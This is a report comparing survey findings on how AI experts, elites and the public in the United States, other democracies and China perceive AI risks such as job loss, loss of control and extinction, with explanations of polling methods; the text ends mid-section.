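# Expert, Elite and Public Opinion on AI Risk in Democracies and in China

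## Who is compared, and what surveys mean by AI risk

Opinion on AI risk means how likely people think harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are, and how much those harms worry them. Researchers have measured it in earnest for only a few years. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) covers 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 onward, and more than half date from 2023 or 2024, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

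In the United States, the public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who work on it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so any serious international agreement on the dangers would need both governments. It is harder than poll results suggest to establish whether people in the two countries want such an agreement, and whether their wishes matter.

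### Experts, elites and the public

AI experts here are the people whom surveys have sampled as researchers or builders of AI. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so each research team decides who counts. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a pair of American surveys from 2024, researchers listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in the previous two years. They found 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, emailed the 7,933 whose addresses they could trace, and received 1,013 completed surveys. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, one of the largest technical meetings in the field, to the AI in Finance Summit New York and a conference on fairness and accountability. A bank manager who gave a talk on fraud detection could therefore count as an expert alongside an engineer who trains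 models.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) instead let respondents describe themselves as academics or industry professionals in AI, then dropped those who rated their own general or technical knowledge of AI below 3 on a five-point scale. That left 76 practitioners, mostly in Europe. Both studies compare "practitioners" or "experts" with the public, but a person could easily qualify for one group and not the other.

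Elites are people with direct influence on policy or on AI companies, such as politicians, officials, policy advisers and executives. There are few of them and they rarely fill in questionnaires, so there is little evidence about their views. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI. They surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, from counties, municipalities and townships. Of these officials, 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would make decisions about AI in the next few years. "Elite" can therefore include both a township official who makes no decisions about AI and a chief executive who decides when to release a new model.

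The public is the adult population of a country, as sampled in mass surveys, but not every sample labeled "general public" fits this definition. Loakman and Lin recruited their 212 members of the "general public" through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site for finding survey participants. Because of how they were recruited, their answers do not describe the adults of any particular country.

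The groups also overlap. The head of an AI laboratory who trained as a researcher is an expert, a member of the elite and a member of the public. Hatz and colleagues ran into the same problem when they sorted earlier surveys by audience. They counted scientists and researchers as experts, but academics as elites, along with company managers and entrepreneurs. The practical solution is to classify respondents by how the survey team found them. If Pew had picked the laboratory head from a conference program, the answer would count as an expert's. If someone had interviewed the same person as a company leader, it would count as an elite one. Small differences between experts and elites therefore deserve little weight, since some of the same people could be counted in either group.

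### Four things that pollsters call AI risk

A headline saying that people "fear AI" can rest on any of four quite different questions.

Some pollsters ask whether AI does more good than harm overall. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Respondents to such a question weigh everything they have in mind about AI. Someone annoyed by customer-service chatbots can choose "more harm", while someone who takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously can still choose "more good" because AI helps them at work.

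Other questions concern everyday harms, such as job loss, fraud, false information and loss of privacy. Surveys are most useful on these harms, partly because people already have some experience of them. Of the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 48% expected fewer jobs in their community.

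Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Pollsters seldom ask about it in those words. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That is a similar but distinct concern, because an AI system could do damage on its own initiative and still be easy to switch off. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) doing so.

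Extinction risk is the risk that AI ends humanity. It doesn't require loss of control, since people could in principle use an obedient AI system to build a weapon that killed everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about this outcome. A Quinnipiac University poll used softer wording. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned.

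Quinnipiac's 73% figure measures concern, and the poll did not ask for a probability. A person can be somewhat concerned about an event they consider very unlikely, as many people are about plane crashes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, therefore goes a step beyond the question in taking the figure to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. The result does show that the idea no longer strikes most Americans as absurd.

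Older research contains little on the two severe risks. Biały and colleagues found that 39% of the studies they reviewed, the largest group, dealt with AI in general, and almost none dealt with artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to match people across most kinds of task. Polls from 2026 have begun to fill this gap in the United States. Much less data exists for other countries, and only 8.4% of the papers in the review cover China, compared with 28.3% for the United States.

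### Divergence between groups

Keeping the four questions separate matters because two groups can disagree on one and agree on another. Suppose 60% of a country's public and 20% of its AI experts say that AI will do more harm than good, while 45% of each group worry about losing control of it. A newspaper could then truthfully report either that experts are much less pessimistic about AI than the public or that the two groups are equally worried about it.

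Divergence is the difference between two groups' answers to the same or a closely matched question. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence* reports that the public is far less enthusiastic about AI than experts are, although similar shares of both groups want more control and regulation.

Two groups can be compared only if their survey questions match closely, including the answer options. Roser collected five high-quality American surveys from 2026 and found that the answers shift a good deal with the options offered. When Pew asked whether AI made people more excited or more concerned and let them answer "equally", 37% chose that option and only 9% were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good. Both pollsters sampled American adults, but if one had polled experts instead,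 the 25-point difference might have been mistaken for a disagreement between experts and the public.

### How to read a survey number

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew, for example, mails invitations to randomly chosen home addresses. An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for payment. Much of the evidence on Chinese opinion comes from such panels.

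Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared probability and opt-in samples with 28 official benchmarks on matters such as voting, health and work. The probability samples missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Individual errors can be far larger. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of American adults under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. When Pew put the statement to its own randomly recruited panel, only 3% of that age group agreed. Random recruitment does not guarantee accuracy either, because most people decline to take part. The response rate for Pew's 2024 survey of the public was 3% across all stages of recruitment.

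Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. They count the answers of under-represented groups more, and those of over-represented groups less, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. This works only when the makeup of the population is known. No census of AI experts exists, so Pew left its expert answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded.

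The margin of error is the range around a poll result within which the true figure probably lies, given the role of chance in who is sampled. Pollsters usually set it so that the range would include the true figure in 95 of 100 samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer that half of them give, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 2.7 points for 1,320 people. Weighting the responses widens the margin. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 Americans in the summer of 2026 and reported a margin of 3.48 points, because it estimated that weighting and the sample design multiplied the variance by 1.67.

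The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's figure, because both have sampling error. Pew gives a margin of 1.6 points for its public sample and 3.1 for its experts, which combine to about 3.5 for the difference between them, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. The expert margin also does not account for the seven in eight people who never answered Pew's email. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, explains that the margin applies only to probability samples and does not cover mistakes from badly designed questions or interviews. Opt-in polls are not probability samples, so "±3 points" beneath one implies precision it does not have.

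Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A question about AI cannot measure it, because the question itself brings AI to mind. Gallup (2026) uses an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*, from February 2026, 29% of Americans named the government or poor leadership and 20% named immigration, with the economy and inflation next. A person can sincerely tell one pollster that AI might threaten human survival and another that the country's biggest problem is the price of food, and a politician is likely to care more about the second answer.

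### Two political systems

Public opinion influences policy differently in the United States and China. American politicians compete for votes, so a position on AI can win or lose them an election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Commenting afterward in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, the political scientist Matt Levendusky said there were "real potential rewards to either party" that could win the public over. Politicians also influence voters, who tend to follow their own party's politicians on polarized issues, as Hatz and colleagues point out. In China the Communist Party rules alone and voters cannot remove it. Its leaders still have reason to pay attention to public opinion, because discontent can turn into protest,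 and they follow it through internal polls, petitions, online comments and consultations on draft laws. But the Party chooses which complaints to answer, and it uses its control of the media to shape the opinions it measures. Some citizens may also hide their real views from pollsters, which political scientists call preference falsification.

China cannot represent all authoritarian states. Vietnam has a single ruling party but no AI industry of comparable size, the United Arab Emirates is a federation of monarchies that invests heavily in AI, and Russia holds presidential elections without real competition. Differences between Chinese and American opinion also need not come from the political system. India is a democracy, but Indians resemble the Chinese in their optimism about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which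 people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Income and familiarity with AI might therefore explain part of the apparent effect of the political system.

This report examines two questions. The first is whether American citizens are more worried about AI than their country's experts and elites, while Chinese citizens are less worried than theirs. The second is whether these differences affect the two governments' ability to reach agreements on frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time.

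## What the public in democracies says about AI risk

More Americans take a negative view of AI than a positive one, however pollsters ask the question. All five surveys that Roser compared, each with a probability sample, show this pattern. The table lists them with a sixth, from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC).

| Pollster | Field dates, 2026 | Sample and method | Result |
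|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults, by telephone | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 adults, online | 9% chose the positive answer |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults, online | More negative answers than positive ones |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults, randomly recruited panel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
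| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, online and by telephone | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults, randomly recruited panel | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

The AP-NORC result, which Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), has a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found nearly the same share, 63%, in an earlier poll in February, even though Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did.

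People who say AI is developing "too fast" can have quite different worries, and sometimes one person has several. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job but also brought up *The Terminator*.

### Jobs and daily life

Most Americans expect AI to cut jobs. In a Gallup and Bentley survey reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6% expected it to add jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, seven in ten expected job losses.

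Fewer people fear for their own jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 41% of those with a job were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them the job or some of their hours. In 2023, 24% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might replace their jobs, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Annenberg's question also covered reduced hours, so the real rise is probably smaller than 17 points.

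In a September 2026 CNN poll, 48% of respondents said AI was already hurting their personal finances and 18% said it was helping (The Yeshiva World, *AI ANXIETY*, 2026).

In March 2026, YouGov asked the same people to rate their concern about everyday harms and extinction on the same scale, though it asked about technology in general. 84% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The figure was 43% among people who had worked in the technology industry, so working there seems to make little difference.

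### Loss of control and extinction

In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival, almost twice YouGov's figure. The difference is probably due in part to wording, since Quinnipiac told respondents only that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

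Fewer people tend to agree when a question is worded more strongly. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers a September poll that used "end" instead of "threaten". In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of registered voters said human extinction because of AI was likely. The wording can't explain the whole spread from 27% to 73%, because the polls also differ in date and in whom they sampled. YouGov's question did not mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Still, the results are compatible if roughly a quarter of Americans think extinction from AI is likely and a much larger group thinks it is possible enough to worry about.

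In 2023, Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. 54% said threaten and 31% said help, but people who expected both had to pick one. The 73% comes from a question without that choice, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that fear of extinction grew by 19 points.

Evidence on loss of control is more indirect. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This shows that people value control, but not how likely they think they are to lose it. The CNN poll is slightly more direct evidence. Nearly nine in ten respondents were more concerned than excited about the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence, but a person could have that concern without expecting humans to lose control of AI.

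### Regulation, slowing down and pausing

Support for regulating AI is high, even when pollsters mention a trade-off. In September, 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were very or somewhat important, though that is hard to disagree with. When asked the more demanding question of whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% said yes and 9% were opposed. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% put innovation first.

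Results were similar in a 2025 Gallup survey, where 80% of respondents wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted to develop AI capabilities as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness, which had no obvious reason to want this result. But the tradeoff was abstract in both polls, and nobody asked respondents whether they would accept higher prices or a smaller pension in return for safer AI.

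Support for a full stop depends heavily on which other options pollsters offer. In an October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who support a pause when asked about one would probably accept something milder.

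Polls of Americans from 2023, compared by the research group AI Impacts, show how much the framing of a question can change the answers. When the polling firm Public First offered continuing at the current pace as an option, 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. Data for Progress gave an argument for each side, and 56% agreed with the case for slowing. Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, and 75% picked unchecked AI development over regulation that slowed it down. In every poll, more people favored caution than speed. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* found the same in January 2024. After being told that AI could make them richer and that it posed safety risks, 47% of respondents leaned toward slowing down, 24% toward speeding up and 29% toward neither.

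It is less clear whom Americans would trust to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A 2026 Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how the most advanced AI develops, the most popular answers included international scientific organizations and national regulators, while AI companies came fourth. That suggests some openness to governing AI across borders, although scientific bodies are easier to support than a treaty with a rival power.

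### Party, age and sex

In the polls that AI Impacts reviewed, people who were young, male, college-educated or Democrats tended to be more optimistic about AI in 2023. By 2026 the party pattern had reversed. Pew's June survey found that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and in the AP-NORC poll 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

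The gap between the parties may have widened during 2026. In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,604 adult citizens from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September. That month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. One plausible reason is that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and Republican voters may be following him. But the polls' questions and samples differ, and on one measure the gap was already wide early in the year, when Annenberg's survey found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about their own jobs.

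Democrats and Republicans agree more about what the government should do. Similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. In the Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored keeping safety rules even if that meant slower development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to care about competing with China.

Polls disagree about which age groups worry more about AI. Fox News found voters aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast, and the Economist/YouGov poll found adults under 45 more relaxed about the pace than older ones. But AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Part of the reason could be that young people's opinions changed during the year. Gallup (2026) reported that American attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement,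 especially among young adults. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good. Young registered voters, whom Fox polled, may also differ from young people in general.

There is less evidence on differences between men and women, but it is more consistent. Fox News found that women were more likely than men to think AI was moving too fast, and men were more optimistic in the 2023 polls.

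### Australia and other democracies

Australians have become more worried too. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, covers polling by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 2024, 52% said that the potential risks of AI outweighed its potential benefits to society. The share reached 64% in March 2026 and 65% in the latest survey, published in November. The one-point rise since March could be due to chance, but the 13-point rise since 2024 is far too large for that. Lowy asked people to weigh risks against benefits, so its question is closer to Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" question than to Quinnipiac's question on human survival. As in the United States, jobs are a major concern. In a separate Pew survey, 76% of Australians expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

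The Centre for the Governance of AI's review found that Britons resemble Americans in their relative pessimism about AI. But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. American worry may therefore be a poor guide to how voters feel in democracies generally.

### Whether the worry is shallow

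A skeptic can accept all these figures and still doubt that they matter, arguing that people who really believed AI might kill everyone would put it near the top of the country's problems, and hardly anyone does. The best evidence for this is Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The poll also found that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

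The figures imply that roughly 7% of voters who expect extinction ranked AI among their top issues (about 2 of 27 percentage points), compared with 5% to 6% of all other voters (about 4 of 73). Given rounding, these rates are indistinguishable, so believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

Saying that voters don't care about AI is still too strong. A voter who can list only two issues and is struggling to pay the rent may leave out something they care about a lot. People also tend to name problems that the government could do something about soon, and many don't see a party that would act on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Gallup's open question in February is a stricter test, and AI was not among the four leading answers.

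Trend data are the best evidence against the charge that public opinion on AI is shallow. If people made up answers when polled, the totals should shift with the news. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. The share who were mainly excited halved between 2021 and 2026, from 18% to 9%. This pattern suggests that opinion is settled, although the totals could also stay steady if people changed their minds in both directions.

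Other polls suggest that worry has grown recently. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives rose by 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in September. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% between 2025 and 2026. Pew's figure rose only from 50% to 52%, perhaps because people who have become slightly more worried may still choose its middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast in 2023, compared with the 63% and 64% that Pew and AP-NORC found in 2026. The pollsters differ, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

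Stable or rising worry shows that the opinion is real, but not that it changes votes, and the skeptic claims that it has little political force. The evidence on this may be dated, because Jain's poll and Gallup's open question both came before September 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents were prominent in the news. In the CNN poll that month, nearly two-thirds of registered voters said that AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress.

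This two-thirds isn't directly comparable to Jain's 6%. CNN named the issue for respondents, who could also call any number of other issues very important. It also combined AI with data centers, which are unpopular for local reasons such as energy costs, so some voters may have had those concerns in mind. Annenberg found that 49% of Americans opposed building new data centers in their area and 21% were in favor.

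## AI experts and the public compared in democracies

Comparing experts' worry about AI with the public's requires asking both groups matching questions, as Pew Research Center did in 2024. It surveyed 5,410 American adults between August 12 and 18, and 1,013 experts who were conference authors or speakers between August 14 and October 31.

### Jobs, daily life and regulation

Experts were much more hopeful than the public about what AI would do for them and for the country. The two groups gave similar answers about what might go wrong and about regulation.

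| Answer in Pew's 2024 surveys | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
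| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | 58% |

Pew also found large gaps between experts and the public on medical care, the economy, education and art. Only about one in ten people in either group expected AI to be good for elections.

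Experts and the public disagree less about job losses when asked about specific occupations. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about half or more expected fewer for journalists, software engineers and factory workers. Truck drivers were a clear exception, with 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs. The public was more likely than experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. So experts foresee AI replacing people in many jobs, but fewer of them think the total number of jobs will fall.

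Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, as did 53% of experts. Similarly, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. This agreement is broad but somewhat vague, because people who say there is "too little regulation" may want different rules. An expert may be thinking of biased hiring software, while a citizen may be thinking of layoffs.

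British evidence is similar. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analyzed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They reused some questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Among the public, the figures were 57% and 28%. More than a third of the public, but under 1% of researchers, said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

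Researchers and the public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the two groups to differ markedly, but on harms they mostly did not. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample was British, although the researchers based in Britain answered much like the rest.

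### How each group weighs risk against benefit

A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on how people reach an overall view. Each participant saw 15 short statements, drawn at random from a set of 71, about what AI might do within ten years, from "independently drives automobiles" to "destroys humanity". The 1,100 members of the public came from a commercial panel that roughly matched the German population. The 119 experts were academics recruited through the team's contacts and lists of recent authors and speakers. Most worked in Germany, and half had five years of experience or less.

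For each statement, respondents rated how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would see it as positive or negative overall. The answers were converted to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating across all statements | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Personal risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
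| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The absolute scores depend on which statements the team happened to write, so the experts' slightly negative score (−4) does not mean they disliked AI. The differences between the groups are more informative. Experts expected more of these developments to happen than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much each person's ratings of risk and benefit contributed to their rating of overall value. With all ratings expressed as fractions between −1 and +1, the equations are:

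- Experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

In their overall views, experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, and the public gave it about twice as much. Ratings of benefit and risk explained 82% of the variation in the public's overall views and 55% in the experts', so experts had reasons for their judgments that the survey did not capture.

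This difference in weighting explains almost none of the gap in average value, though the paper gives it a good deal of attention. Putting the public's average ratings of risk and benefit (0.35 and −0.05) into the experts' equation gives about −0.20, which matches the public's own average value rating. The experts weigh risk more lightly, but they also start from a lower baseline, and on average the two effects cancel out. The groups differ in overall value because they see different amounts of risk and benefit. When the team ran the same analysis across the 71 statements instead of across people, the weights on risk were nearly equal, at −0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public.

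For example, experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (+57 against +46). But they rated that outcome as roughly neutral (+3), while the public rated it clearly negative (−34). Each expert saw only 15 statements, so each expert figure here is based on about 25 people, and small differences on single statements mean little.

### Extinction and loss of control

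Two of the German statements concerned severe risks, and experts rated both as much less likely within ten years than the public did. For "AI destroys humanity", the average likelihood was −76 among experts and −20 among the public. For "can no longer be controlled by humans", it was −24 among experts and +18 among the public. But experts viewed loss of control at least as negatively as the public did (−51 against −46).

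The public's scores may exaggerate how many Germans expected catastrophe. The public rated the value of AI destroying humanity at only −43. It is more likely that many people gave cautious answers near the middle of every scale, or did not take the statement seriously, than that they found the end of humanity only moderately bad. Cautious answers would also pull the likelihood score toward the middle, and that score, −20, corresponds to the mildest "will not happen" option on the questionnaire.

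Press reports have claimed that only about 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction. The figure comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, who asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The paper supports the figure, with 3.4% of answers falling under existential risk, which the team defined as fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

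However, the team counted several closely related worries separately. Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems act on human values and stay under human direction, accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, unspecified safety fears for 1.6% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Each answer could fall into up to three categories, so these shares overlap by an unknown amount. Together with existential risk, they cover between 4% and 12% of answers, and the upper figure would put the group level with malicious use.

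The question also asks for a single top worry, and a researcher can take extinction seriously without naming it first. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues object that researchers are not forecasters and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The objection is fair, but their own question shows only which worry researchers put first, not how likely they think the others are.

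Specialists in AI risk give much higher estimates of serious harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's reasoning and can revise their ratings. The panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, assuming no new safety measures. The highest figure among the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. These are not estimates of extinction, because "catastrophic" outcomes included both more than a million deaths and financial losses above $100 billion.

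The most quoted comparison on extinction uses a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates by their student association, about 40% agreed.

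With samples of these sizes, chance alone can't produce a 30-point gap. But neither group consists of experts, the surveys took place at different times, and Harvard undergraduates are not typical young people. The signatories can't stand in for an expert sample either, because they chose to sign. Kestin and Soares put the same statement to people at a Harvard book event in March 2026, and 93% of the 89 who completed both questionnaires agreed before the event began. The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, so the audience was not typical. Across these groups, agreement with the same statement ranges from 40% to 93%.

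### How fast each group expects AI to improve

The public worries more than experts but expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

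Experts also expected AI to be more important in 2040 than the public did. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts' average forecast was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25.

Experts may be wrong about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three earlier AI benchmarks. If they are underestimating progress again, the public's slower forecast is even less accurate than theirs.

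The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows a smaller gap in optimism between experts and the public than Pew did. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of the institute's experts and 42% of its public group expected it to be positive. Pew's figures on almost the same question were 56% and 17%, so nearly all of the difference is in the public's answers. American opinion did not become that much more favorable between 2024 and 2026. The difference probably arose because the institute drew its public group largely from people who had taken an active part in earlier research, and weighting cannot remove an unusual interest in forecasting.

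Experts in the panel were as pessimistic as the public about one subject, relationships. About 68% of experts and 67% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful ones.

### Optimistic on average, with an alarmed minority

Experts can be more optimistic than the public on average and still include people who are extremely alarmed, because their opinions are more spread out. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the researchers' median answer was 5%, so at least half of them answered 5% or less. The mean was 16.2%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, considers it effectively zero.

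The surveys don't show that alarm is more common among experts than among ordinary citizens. In the poll for *The Argument*, 27% of registered voters said extinction from AI was likely. Alarmed experts hold the view more firmly and specifically than alarmed citizens do, and some have made it their career.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what divides them. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters:

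- **AI as a controllable tool.** People who thought that future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that humans could switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They wanted advanced AI sooner.
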